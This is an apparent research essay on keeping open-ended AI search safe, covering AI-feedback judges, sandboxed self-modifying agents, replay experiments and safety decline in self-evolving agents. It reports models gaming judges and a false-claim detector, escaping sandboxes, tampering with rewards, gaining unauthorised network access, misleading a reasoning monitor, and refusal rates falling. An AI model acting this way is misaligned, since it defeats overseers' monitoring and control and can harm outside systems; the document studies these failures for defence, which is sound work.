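The model agreed with people on the kind of text roughly as often as people agreed with each other. But by human ratings, the full method barely beat repeating one fixed prompt, and people liked the fixed prompt's texts slightly more. The full method had a clearer lead over the methods that built up a pool of examples without sorting them into kinds.

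In a later test, GPT-4 wrote, classified and rated poems in five genres and five tones. After 200 rounds, the search had a QD score of 130, against 76 for 200 independent poems. But asking GPT-4 for a poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time did as well as the best version of the search, except with an older version of GPT-4.

Bradley, Dai and colleagues suspect that the search learned to exploit the model that rated its texts. The model's ratings mostly matched human opinion, but less closely for texts it rated between 0.995 and 1. Some of these may have contained phrases that raised the score without improving the text. The researchers suggest training the model to spot such texts, or using several different models in the hope that they won't all overrate the same ones.

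The designer also still has to name the ways texts can differ. When the researchers sorted the stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. One possible fix is to ask a language model which differences a reader would care about.

### Learning the differences from people

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, learned the descriptor from people's judgments of similarity. A person sees three artifacts, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and says whether x₂ or x₃ is more like x₁. Each artifact x has a short list of numbers, z, which a trainable formula computes from its features and which serves as its descriptor. If the person picks x₂, training adjusts the formula to reduce the loss

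max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is the distance between two descriptors and m is a margin that the designer sets.

Suppose x₁ is a picture of a red car, x₂ a blue car and x₃ a horse, and the margin is 1. The person says that the cars are more alike, but the current formula puts the red car 2 from the blue car and only 1.5 from the horse. The loss is 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. If training changes these distances to 1 and 2.5, the loss is 0, because the red car is now closer to the blue car than to the horse by more than the margin. After training on many such judgments, the descriptor reflects the differences that people notice.

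The first artifacts in a search are random and mostly poor, so judgments about them may not suit the better ones that come later. Ding, Zhang and colleagues therefore collect new judgments on samples from the archive as the search goes on, update the formula, and restart the search from its current artifacts with the new descriptor. On standard problems with a robot arm and a maze, the method did about as well as a search with a hand-written descriptor, and better than methods that learn a descriptor from the data without feedback. It also made an image generator's pictures more varied, and people in user studies preferred them. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a similar method that trains a descriptor for MAP-Elites on people's answers to queries.

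The two approaches differ in where the human signal comes from. OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and quality-diversity through AI feedback draw on text that people wrote for other purposes, so nobody looks at the new artifacts. This signal is easy to obtain and covers almost any subject, and the designer can ask for it in plain words. But it may be least reliable for artifacts unlike anything in the training data. Faldor and colleagues think that a model could generalise well beyond human data if it sees a growing archive of discoveries, but they leave this for future research.

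Similarity judgments let people react to the actual artifacts, including kinds that did not exist when the search began. But they provide much less information, because a person who calls two artifacts alike has not said whether either is good, interesting or safe. A model can also make these judgments in place of people. The image experiment used DreamSim, a model of how people judge the similarity of images.

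### Interest as a limit on the search

One argument for counting a model of human interest as a constraint is that it redirects much of the search. In the example of 1,010 tasks, the model moved about 90% of the agent's practice from one set of tasks to another. Unlike a hand-written descriptor, a language model can also respond to anything in an artifact's description or code. Given the design of the robot with the steel cable, it might detect the cable even though nobody had listed cables as a danger.

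Under Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, what counts as interesting depends on what the observer chooses to learn about, so designers have to decide who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues treat humans as the most important observers, because the purpose is to make things people value, and they argue that this narrows the search space considerably. They think foundation models can then guide the search efficiently towards artifacts that matter to humans.

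Their safety argument rests on the limits of human memory. They imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles, which stay new and understandable until the reader's memory is full. The reader then starts to forget, and an article on the chain rule in calculus becomes harder to follow without the definition of a derivative. A superhuman AI might have a much larger memory and go on finding its own output novel and learnable after people had lost track of it. They conclude that, for safety, a human has to be the one who judges whether the output is novel and learnable.

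This conclusion raises a difficulty for the methods above, since the observer in OMNI-EPIC is GPT-4o. If a model remembers more than any person, it could approve artifacts that no person understands, unless it judges them as a person would rather than by what it can follow itself. Independent tests are needed to determine whether such judges share people's tastes and values.

An artifact that people can understand can still be harmful. Clear instructions for making a poison are dangerous partly because they are easy to understand. People also write a great deal about weapons, crime and disasters because they find them interesting, so a model that perfectly captured human interest would rate them as interesting too. Similarity judgments have the same weakness. If people judge a dangerous artifact to be very different from the rest, the learned descriptor gives it its own cell, and the search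 keeps the best example it can find for that cell.

### What the proponents claim about harm

Proponents of this view mainly make claims about taste and relevance. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues claim that a foundation model helps an agent concentrate on worthwhile tasks. In an appendix they propose that such models could also help a search avoid harm, but they do not test this. Bradley, Dai and colleagues claim that the model and people agree reasonably well about a text's quality and kind. Their ethics statement covers only the treatment of the human raters, and they present the suspected exploitation of the judge as an example of the risks of open-ended search. Ding, Zhang and colleagues expect more varied output to help exploration, serve individual tastes and offset bias.

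Faldor and colleagues come closest to building in harm avoidance. They write that advanced AI will benefit society only if researchers deal with its risks, including those specific to open-ended search. They instruct Claude 3 Opus, which proposes the tasks, to make sure its designs do no harm to humans and fit human values and ethics. They give no such instruction to GPT-4o, which judges the proposals, so it could pass a harmful task for being novel or fun to watch. One task that passed was to knock down a tower of blocks. This is harmless in a simulator, but the listed criteria don't distinguish destroying something from building it. The researchers did not test what effect the instruction about harm had.

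The simulator probably did more than either model to keep OMNI-EPIC safe, since a simulated robot cannot physically hurt anyone. Faldor and colleagues regard the restriction to one simulator as a limitation. They would like the system to generate any code, which could include downloading and installing software or writing a new simulator.

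## The view that limits belong around the search, not inside it

OMNI-EPIC ran its robots in simulation, so they were harmless whatever tasks they attempted. The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents rely mainly on limits of this kind. The search is largely free to propose and select artifacts, but the researchers restrict where the artifacts run, what they can access and what leaves the laboratory.

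### Limits that need no understanding

The best argument for this approach is that a boundary works even if nobody understands the artifact inside it. Anyone can stop a program after ten minutes without knowing whether it would ever have finished. A computer with no network connection cannot send files to a stranger, whatever program it runs. Neither limit requires predicting what the program will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

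Let d(x) be the harm that artifact x does while the search is running, and H the most harm that any program could do with the computing time, files and connections inside the boundary. As long as the boundary holds,

d(x) ≤ H for every artifact x.

If a search runs on a rented, disconnected machine with copies of some public files and $500 of computing time, the worst any artifact can do during the run is waste the $500 and spoil the copies. This holds however many artifacts the search produces and however novel they are. Similarly, designers who tested every robot in a locked, empty room would be safe from the robot with the steel cable even if they had never thought of it.

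A limit around the search can still influence it. An agent that runs out of time fails its task, so slow agents tend to have fewer descendants.

### The safeguards in two self-modifying systems

| Safeguard | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Sandboxes from which agents cannot change the host computer | Containers with a restricted workspace |
| Resources | Limits on time and computing resources | Limits on time, memory and computing power |
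| Network | Limited access | No general access, but a local copy of common software packages |
| Records | Complete lineage of code changes and scores | Every prompt, tool call, output, code change, failure and score |
| Human oversight | Monitoring of scores and code changes | Oversight of all experiments |

The software packages are a deliberate exception to the hyperagents' boundary. Agents can install them and use them in their own code, so any estimate of H has to include what the packages make possible.

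The records let researchers trace a bad change to its source and return to an earlier version. This is fairly easy in both systems because the underlying model never changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the code, prompts and tools around a model as faster and more easily reversible than changes to the model itself. But restoring old code does not undo what the agent has already done outside the sandbox.

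Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. Their main run produced 80 agents in about two weeks, few enough for a person to read every change. However, they attribute the safety of the work partly to the limited abilities of the models then available, so the result is little evidence of how well the same safeguards would work with stronger models.

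### What the search may not edit

Neither system lets agents change how the search scores them. If an agent that solves 20% of its tasks could change its recorded score to 99%, its weight in the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula for choosing parents would rise about 21-fold, even though it solved no more tasks than before. Its descendants could then inherit the method.

The rule that picks parents matters for the same reason, since an agent that could rewrite it could favour its own descendants. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let hyperagents edit this rule in only one preliminary experiment. Otherwise they kept it fixed, like the other off-limits parts, for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. Zhang, Hu and colleagues draw their boundary less clearly. Their main text limits changes to the agent's own code, but their ethics statement also includes "evaluation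 harnesses" in the scope of self-improvement.

Eurisko's history supports keeping the judge outside the search. Ren and colleagues write that the program's practical success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted its output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

An evaluator that agents cannot edit can still be a poor measure, because agents can learn tricks that work only on the tasks it scores. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore withheld a set of test tasks from the agents until the final evaluation. They note that agents can still game the training tasks.

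The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on the Polyglot coding benchmark show how a wider test can expose an inflated score. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, it rose from 14.2% to only 30.7%, so about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over. Some of that gap may be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. A wider test of coding ability still does not measure harm.

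The fixed parts may not stay fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that fixing them improves safety but prevents full self-modification. They suggest that future systems could progressively modify the search loop, the evaluation, the environment in which they run and eventually their hardware. Each of these steps would let the search change part of its boundary.

### The builders' own doubts

Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, the loop could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next. A sandbox does nothing about this, because it limits what agents can do without affecting which agents the search selects. Repeated changes could also make the agents' code too complicated for people to understand, making the lineage less useful as a record.

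Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect that self-improving systems could change much faster than people can audit them, and that safeguards such as sandboxes may become "increasingly strained or infeasible". They think society will have to decide how far to trust such systems without constant human checks.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem in ordinary training. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

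### When a boundary fails

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. It also faulted the models, which tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and took harmful actions to complete their tasks.

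These incidents involved models working on set tasks, so they do not show how often an open-ended search would escape. They do show that the limit H is only as reliable as the configuration that enforces it. Suppose a search starts a new sandbox for each of 80 agents on each of 60 tasks, and one sandbox in a thousand has a fault. About five of the 4,800 sandboxes would be faulty, and the chance that none would be is below 1%. If all the sandboxes share one configuration, it only has to be checked once, but a mistake in it affects every sandbox.

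Having records did not mean every problem was found quickly either. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and missed an incident from January, which it found in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter that flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found no other cases as serious. A complete log on that scale helps only if another AI can read it reliably.

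OpenAI had similar trouble. It upgraded its security after a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the upgrades proved insufficient (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The shut-off mechanism also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In October OpenAI said it would end internet access for its most advanced models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

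OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the arrangements that followed. Training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also widened its monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that the July incident had shown isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

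Anthropic reached much the same conclusion. It had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for cybersecurity tests bar internet access by default and require a configuration check before every evaluation and a monitor that can end a test in real time.

These extra layers give up some of the simplicity that made boundaries attractive because a monitor, unlike a disconnected cable, has to interpret what it sees and can be misled. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards and found that it would have missed the most serious of the four incidents. The model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated that description as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

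### Pressure from inside the search

The case for leaving the search free assumes that what happens inside it does not affect how well the boundary holds, but Anthropic's research suggests that it does. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

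This was one experiment with a trained model, and the simulated tests may not predict real behaviour. But an open-ended search that rewards benchmark scores could have a similar effect, because any agent that gains by reaching beyond its task has more descendants. If so, the choice of reward affects how many candidates will test the boundary around the search, and designers cannot treat the search and its boundary as separate problems.

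### A part that can halt the rest

Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a middle ground between limits around the search and limits inside it. They consider building written principles of good behaviour into a self-improving system from the start, but note that the system would need a reason to keep them as it changes. One option they raise is a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, but that the rest cannot modify. They have not built or tested this.

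Such a part would have to stay out of the agents' reach, detect when to act, and stop the system. An ordinary boundary, such as running it on a separate computer, can keep it out of reach. Some events, such as an unexpected internet connection, are easy to detect, but recognising a harmful plan would require the kind of judgement that the other limits do without. The failure at OpenAI shows that stopping the system may not work either.

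Halting an agent also affects selection if the halted agent leaves no descendants. The remaining agents are those that never triggered a halt, either because they behaved well or because the monitor missed their misbehavior. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent improved its score by gaming a detector of false claims about tool use. Anthropic adjusted the monitor in its training environments to avoid rewarding models for evading it. An open-ended search would need a similar precaution, such as pausing the whole run so a person can investigate, instead of discarding the agent and continuing.

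### What leaves the boundary

Even a perfect boundary limits only d(x), the harm done during the search. An artifact is useful only if something leaves the sandbox, and the bound H does not cover any harm done after that. A program that could do nothing worse than waste $500 during the search may have access to a company's customer records once somebody installs it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues plan to release their code with sandboxing on by default, and they discourage people from running it without a sandbox or in security-sensitive settings. They cannot enforce this, because anyone with the code can remove the sandbox.

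Developers can check a product again before each wider use. OpenAI requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, it also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. It would like these documents to become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries. But it concedes that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Ecoffet and colleagues raised a similar objection about predicting an open-ended search.

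For some artifacts, the information itself is dangerous. A search for new drugs might run on a disconnected computer and print only the formula of its best molecule. If that molecule is a poison, a person who reads the formula could start making it. Limits on running time or network access apply equally to poisons and medicines, so somebody has to understand the artifact before it is released.

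## How predictable the products of open-ended search are

The five views disagree about how predictable the search's products are. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, but unpredictability is a safety problem only if the harmful features are among the unpredictable ones. A designer who writes a safety test, changes the novelty score or relies on a model of interest needs some regularity in what the search produces. A sandbox requires no prediction until somebody takes a product out of it.

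A designer might try to predict three different things:

- *The artifact.* This means the exact program, creature or design that the search will produce.
- *Its type.* An observer might expect the next coding agent to have better tools for editing files, without knowing how they will work.
- *Whether it breaks a given rule.* A chess program limited to legal moves is predictable in this respect, although its next game is not.

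A designer who can predict what a search will produce may still be unable to predict how the product will behave. For example, a designer could know that every run will invent a file-editing tool without knowing whether the tool will delete a user's work.

### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. He expected a completely different living world, and doubted that "anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again". He also thought nobody could do the experiment.

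Biologists have since rerun evolution many times on a small scale, as Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) recount in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*. They point out that Gould described two versions of the rerun. One starts from identical conditions, like running a search again with a new random seed. The other starts from slightly different conditions, like running it again after a designer changes one setting.

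Most experiments on this question use microbes. Researchers start several identical populations, keep them in identical conditions and compare the results. The populations often end up similar in overall fitness, less similar in their traits and least similar in their genes. This pattern is encouraging for a designer who needs to predict only what type of product the search will produce. However, populations that are equally fit in the environment where they evolved often differ in fitness in other environments. A safety test may be like one of those other environments, because it often checks behaviour that the search never rewarded.

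Rare outcomes are harder to predict. In one experiment with 12 populations of *E. coli*, only one population had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen by the time the experiment had run for more than 65,000 generations. Replays showed that this depended on particular earlier mutations. If each population had a 1 in 12 chance of evolving the ability, a researcher with only 11 populations would have had a 38% chance of never seeing it, and might have concluded that the bacterium could not evolve it. A designer who runs a search a few times and sees no harmful product could make the same mistake.

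Blount and his co-authors conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that different outcomes become more likely as histories diverge. For example, woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur, uses its fingers. If the same holds for open-ended search, its products will be easier to predict early in a run than late.

### Breeding foxes and releasing toads

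Fox breeders deliberately produced tame animals within 30 generations. They could not have predicted which genes would change, but they got the type of animal they wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues take this as a sign that people can later shape the products of an open-ended process. But the breeders selected for tameness itself, so their success is better evidence about directed search than about a search that rewards novelty.

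Australia's cane toads and killer bees, which resulted from an attempt to increase honey production, caused harm through their behavior among other species. Nobody could have observed that behavior by examining one toad or one bee. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that people should be humble about predicting effects in complex ecologies. For open-ended search, this suggests that a prediction based on studying an artifact alone may fail once the artifact interacts with other software or with people.

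### The forking experiment

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a direct way to measure how much chance matters in an open-ended search:

1. Run the search for a fixed time.
2. Copy its complete state several times.
3. Let each copy continue with a different random seed.
4. Measure how far the copies have drifted apart.

They noted that Taylor and Hallam (1998) and Wagenaar and Adami (2004) had studied chance and history in evolutionary algorithms, but had not considered safety or recent open-ended methods.

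Researchers have since used this design, usually called a replay experiment, with digital organisms as well as microbes. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to run one and give an example. They evolved 1,000 populations of small programs to label a number as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither. In 529 populations, the best program got stuck at passing 75% of the training cases. Only three populations solved the problem. They restarted each of these three from every generation before its solution, 100 times per generation, with a new random seed each time. The share of restarts from a generation that succeeded estimates how likely success was at that point.

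In one population, the odds of success jumped from 1% to 40% in a single generation, while the best score stayed at 75%. Success was practically certain by generation 57, although the solution did not appear until generation 75. In another population, the odds rose from 5% to 62% as the best score moved from 75% to 76%. In the third, the best score rose past 75% without improving the odds, which sometimes fell substantially.

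These results concern success at a task. If rule-breaking follows the same pattern, a search could become very likely to produce an unsafe artifact long before one appears, with no sign of this in its scores. An earlier replay study by Ferguson and others gives a more extreme example. One mutation made a digital organism worse but raised the probability of evolving a form of learning by 64 percentage points, and the learning appeared 26 steps later. A step towards something harmful could look just as unpromising.

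Replays cannot warn a designer during a run, because they take longer than letting the original search finish. Replaying the three populations also took about 36,700 restarts, which was feasible only because the programs were tiny. At the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run, 100 full runs would cost about $2.2 million.

Measurements that need less computation might show when a search is hard to predict. In *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*, Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) restarted artificial-life simulations from exact saved states. In three kinds of simulation, the restarted runs diverged more when different parts of the simulated world were following more varied rules of change in the saved state. This suggests that predictability varies within a run and that a designer could sometimes measure it beforehand,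 though the researchers did not study safety.

### Language models return to familiar ideas

No published experiment seems to have forked a whole language-model search and scored the copies for safety. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) replayed single steps in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They collected 121 runs in which language models evolved code, and picked 36 moments when a run reached a new best score. They then gave a model the original prompt from each moment 10 more times. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original. The median replay still recovered 0.76 of the original score, so much of the improvement was predictable even though the exact program was not.

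*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split across whole runs. A language model evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Each new program had to beat its predecessors. Across 96 independent runs, the programs' results against human-written opponents became more alike, while their code stayed just as varied. This convergence was weak and appeared only in data combined from many runs, so it would not help much in predicting a single run.

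Hyperagents provide a more striking case. In the preliminary experiment where Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule that picks parents, the agents started from random selection. Within the first few rounds, all five runs had independently arrived at versions of the same known method, *upper confidence bound* selection. The method gives each archived agent the value

score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

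where N is the total number of children so far, n is the number this agent has, and c is a weight. The second term is a bonus for agents that have had few children. Suppose c = 1 and N = 20. An agent with a score of 0.8 and nine children gets 0.8 + 0.55 = 1.35, while an agent with a score of 0.4 and no children gets 0.4 + 1.74 = 2.14. The weaker agent therefore becomes the parent.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues compared this with random selection and with their own hand-made rule, using five runs of each. The score is the average on unseen paper-review and robotics tasks, where the starting agent scored 0.030.

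| Rule for picking parents | Median score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.428 | 0.407 to 0.432 |
| Editable by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387 to 0.512 |
| Hand-made | 0.532 | 0.384 to 0.586 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the agents' rules were better than chance or worse than the researchers' rule. The more interesting result is that the agents converged on one method, though not on the details, since they added other features such as bonuses for diversity or extra exploration when progress stalled. The system also did not find a consistently strong rule across runs.

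The five runs started from the same program and used the same underlying models, so they were not fully independent. Upper confidence bound selection is a textbook method that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The agreement between runs may therefore reflect that training more than any general regularity in open-ended search.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model alter a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid change, so selection played no part. They counted how many different program structures appeared, ignoring details such as whether an instruction turned left or right. In 87% of 150 such chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures. An ordinary random mutation method produced about 143.

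Thirty repeats of the same prompt gave similar numbers of structures, but those numbers were hard to guess from the prompt's wording. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140. Models also differed greatly. One run with Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single structure, and one with GPT-5 Mini, with reasoning switched on, produced 225. A designer can measure what a search tends to produce, but would have to measure it again after changing the prompt or the model.

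Someone who thinks open-ended search cannot be bounded could reasonably reply that a search that keeps returning to familiar structures is predictable because it isn't producing much that is new. If better models or prompts make searches more inventive, this kind of predictability may disappear.

### Safety decline in agents that change themselves

Knowing an agent's type also does little to predict whether it will break a rule. The best evidence on rule-breaking comes from AI agents that improve with experience, although most of them have a fixed set of tasks and are not full open-ended searches.

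In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents often became less safe even when nobody was trying to make them unsafe. One coding agent refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code before it collected lessons from its earlier attempts at ordinary software tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. In another system, an algorithm rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its coding, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked harmless, wrote three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous one.

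The direction of these changes was more predictable than their timing. Models trained on data they had generated themselves gradually became less safe. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows that sudden collapse can happen but not how often.

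Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, which only partly worked. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the initial rate.

Later work mostly supports the finding that safety declines. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measured how often attacks succeeded against agents that learned from experience in household and web tasks. With every model tested, the rate rose sharply early on and never returned to its starting level. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

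*SEABench* (2026) gave the same safety tests to evolved agents and to a control group of matching agents that had not evolved. The evolved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 tests (32%) and the unevolved ones failed 833 (24%). Only the evolved agent failed in 514 cases and only the unevolved one failed in 242, so both failed in 591. Testing only the unevolved agents would therefore have predicted just over half of the evolved agents' failures.

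Averages can also hide large differences between runs. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that losses of ability were concentrated in a small number of evolutionary paths, so the average could improve while a few agents became much worse. The system's tests of updates before accepting them agreed with later results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. These were mainly failures of ability, but a safety check based on the same kind of test could have the same weakness.

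Predicting one step ahead may be easier. *DoppelVet* (2026) followed agents through ten generations of changes to themselves. Without a check, 47.41% of starts led to at least one harmful update, and safety declined at some point in 30.39%. Only 7.76% ended with a decline, so many agents recovered, unlike those in the household and web experiments. A checker that compared each proposed update with the current agent reduced the share of starts with a harmful update to 0.86%.

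That is strong evidence that designers can sometimes predict rule-breaking well enough to prevent it. But the checker's accuracy varied between sets of tests. One measure of accuracy is the chance that the checker rates a randomly chosen unsafe case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.970 on one set, 0.771 on a second and 0.694 on a third about using tools in retail.

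### An experiment on rule-breaking

Existing studies either fork a search without measuring safety or measure safety without forking a search. A decisive experiment would do both, and would score whether the products break rules rather than how much they resemble one another. It could work as follows:

1. Choose an archive-based search, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and write a list of rules, such as never reading files outside the workspace and never altering a test.
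2. Ask a separate team to write further rules, and keep these secret from the people who run the search. They would stand in for harms that the designers had not considered.
3. Run the search for a while, save its state and make many copies.
4. Ask forecasters to predict, from the saved state, how often each copy's products will break each rule.
5. Continue every copy with a new random seed, and run a control group whose agents do not evolve.
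6. Test all the products against both lists of rules, and repeat the experiment from later saved states.

The spread between copies matters as much as the average. Two searches, each with 20 copies, could both break a rule in 10% of their products. In the first search, every copy might have a rate between 8% and 12%. In the second, 18 copies might never break the rule while the other two break it in every product. A forecast of 10% would be useful for any copy in the first search but badly wrong for every copy in the second.

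The experiment would need many runs to catch rare failures. If 5% of runs go badly wrong, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. That many full runs on SWE-bench would cost about $1.3 million, so researchers would probably start with a cheaper benchmark.

If forecasts were accurate for both lists of rules, and did not get much worse at later saved states, the search would be regular enough for designers to set limits in advance. If copies from the same state differed widely in how often they broke the rules, the pessimists would be right about that search, even if all its products looked alike. If forecasts were accurate for the first list but not the secret one, designers could limit the harms they think of, but not the others.

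## How much novelty a constraint costs

Limiting a search may make it less inventive, even when its designer can predict it well enough to limit it. Sheth and colleagues describe an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. Safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm, speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, and novelty is how original those artifacts are. The researchers think this trade-off is unavoidable because it follows from the nature of open-ended exploration.

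### A trade-off without a derivation

The paper gives formulas for novelty and risk but none for speed, and nothing that links the three. Its main evidence is OpenClaw, an agent that reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a community registry of more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. The registry grew quickly and had poor security, but there is no slower-growing registry to compare it with. An automatic scan of each new skill might have removed many of the flaws without slowing growth much.

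Sheth and colleagues also make a weaker claim, that a search cannot maximise all three goals at once. This is probably true of any three goals that share a budget. The stronger claim, that a gain in one goal always means a loss in another, is false when a search wastes effort.

Suppose a search has time for 100 tests a day. Forty go to broken programs that achieve nothing and sometimes delete files, and one in ten of the other 60 finds something new, which makes 6 discoveries a day. Now suppose a quick check rejects the broken programs beforehand and takes as long as 5 tests each day. The search can then run 95 tests on working programs and make 9.5 discoveries a day, while also being safer. Once the broken programs are gone, more safety can reduce novelty. A further safety test that takes as long as the original test would halve the number of discoveries to 4.75 a day.

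In practice, searches waste many of the candidates they generate. Sheth and colleagues list wasted resources among the risks of open-ended AI, and note that FunSearch, a system that searches for programs, needed about a million iterations to find a useful method for packing items into bins. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code. Constraints could probably make such searches safer without reducing novelty, provided that the unsafe candidates are among the wasted ones.

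### One criterion at four settings

Soros, Cheney and Stanley measured the effect of a limit in Chromaria by varying how closely a creature had to match the ground where it planted itself before it could reproduce. They ran the world 50 times from the same first creature, for 350,000 reproductions each time. Twenty runs required a match of 87.5%, as in the earlier Chromaria experiments. Ten required 95%, ten required 75%, and in the last ten every creature had a child whatever it did.

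Every 250 reproductions, the researchers sorted the current parents into 216 colour types. The table shows the average number of types that appeared over a whole run and the average number of separate clusters of types that existed at one time. More clusters mean the population has spread into more distinct groups.

| Required match | Colour types seen | Separate clusters | Creatures that planted successfully |
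|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 51 | 1.34 | Share rose during the run |
| 87.5% | 178.5 | 2.24 | Share rose during the run |
| 75% | 216 | 8.59 | Share rose during the run |
| None | 216 | 12.16 | Share fell to zero |

The widest range of behaviour appeared at 75%, the loosest of the three criteria. The experiment had no setting between 75% and no criterion. Without a criterion, the world looked the most varied by colour, but its creatures lost the ability to plant, many crashed into walls, and in every run the world eventually stopped changing. At 95%, the creatures stayed close to the magenta, blue and white of the early population, and the world barely changed.

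The failure without a criterion is weak evidence about safety limits. Planting is a test of competence, and creatures that didn't need to plant lost the skill, but a search without a safety limit could still require its products to work. The failure at 95% is more relevant, because the limit there reduced variety by about three quarters compared with the 75% setting.

The strict runs also show that the rejection rate is a poor measure of how much novelty a limit prevents. Soros and colleagues point out that many creatures can meet even a very strict criterion, and at 95% the share that planted successfully still rose over time. The population had adapted to a narrow range of colours in which the rule was easy to meet. A safety gate that rejects only 2% of candidates could likewise seem to prevent little novelty if the search no longer proposes anything near the boundary.

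In *Genesis* (Sharma, 2026), simulated agents had no performance score and survived by staying within resource limits, which a program adjusted during the search to keep 70% to 90% of the population viable. Evolution remained active in 7 of 12 runs of 10,000 generations, a failure rate of 41.7%. Without the adjustment, the rate rose to over 90%. Complexity stopped growing even in the successful runs. A safety limit could not work this way, because it would loosen when the search was producing the most unsafe candidates. The designer would have to change something else, such as the starting artifact or the way the search makes variants.

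### Losing the ancestors of good results

The stepping-stone objection to constraints is that a gate that removes an artifact also removes every descendant it would have had, and nobody sees what those would have been. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's best run on SWE-bench, for example, agents in the final agent's lineage scored worse than their parents at iterations 4 and 56. A gate that admitted only improvements would have removed them and cut off the lineage that reached 50.0%.

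Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested two versions with less exploration. The one that always chose the best agent as parent supports the objection, because it did worse without weaker agents as parents. The version without an archive did even worse, but for a different reason. It could not go back to a better agent after a bad change.

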